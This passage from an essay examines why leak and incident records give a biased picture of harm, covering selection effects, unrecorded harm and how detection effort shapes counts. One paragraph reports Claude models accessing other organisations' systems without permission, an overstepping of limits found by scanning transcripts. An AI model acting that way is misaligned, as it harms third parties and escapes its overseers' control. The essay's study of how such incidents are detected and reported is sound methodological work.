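Records are much less useful for estimating how often disclosures do harm, because people rarely write down harmless leaks. If ten of a thousand leaks hurt somebody, and the records include half of those ten but only one in a hundred of the others, they contain five harmful leaks and about ten harmless ones. A reader would conclude that a third of leaks do harm, when the true figure is 1 percent. The AI Incident Database shows how this selection happens, because it lists an incident only if it has already been reported elsewhere, unless the incident is a variant of an existing entry.

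There is also an error in the other direction, because some harmful leaks have no recorded harm. A customer who loses money to a fraudster seldom finds out which leak supplied the details. Nobody knows which error is larger, and it probably varies with the kind of information. For example, using a stolen key can leave a trace in a log, but an employer who quietly rejects an applicant after reading their old chatbot conversation leaves none.

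The number of known incidents depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other incidents as serious. A company that had never searched would have reported none, so a count of disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare developers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the October report, which grew out of the same review, doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts or the share of runs in which the incidents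 occurred. The report also leaves out the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems.

Famous disputes are also a biased sample. The bomb article and the H5N1 papers are on record because somebody objected loudly, and the objections changed who paid attention. Successfully kept secrets and dangerous results that scientists decided not to write up leave almost no trace, so we can't use the famous cases to estimate how often restraint works.

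Better records would start with the first question, who learned what, because most reports guess at the answer. Some of the data may already exist. Yan and colleagues note that shared pages on Perplexity, an AI search service, have a view count. If the count were still zero when the owner deleted the page, that would be fairly good evidence that no person had read it there, although an archive might still have a copy.
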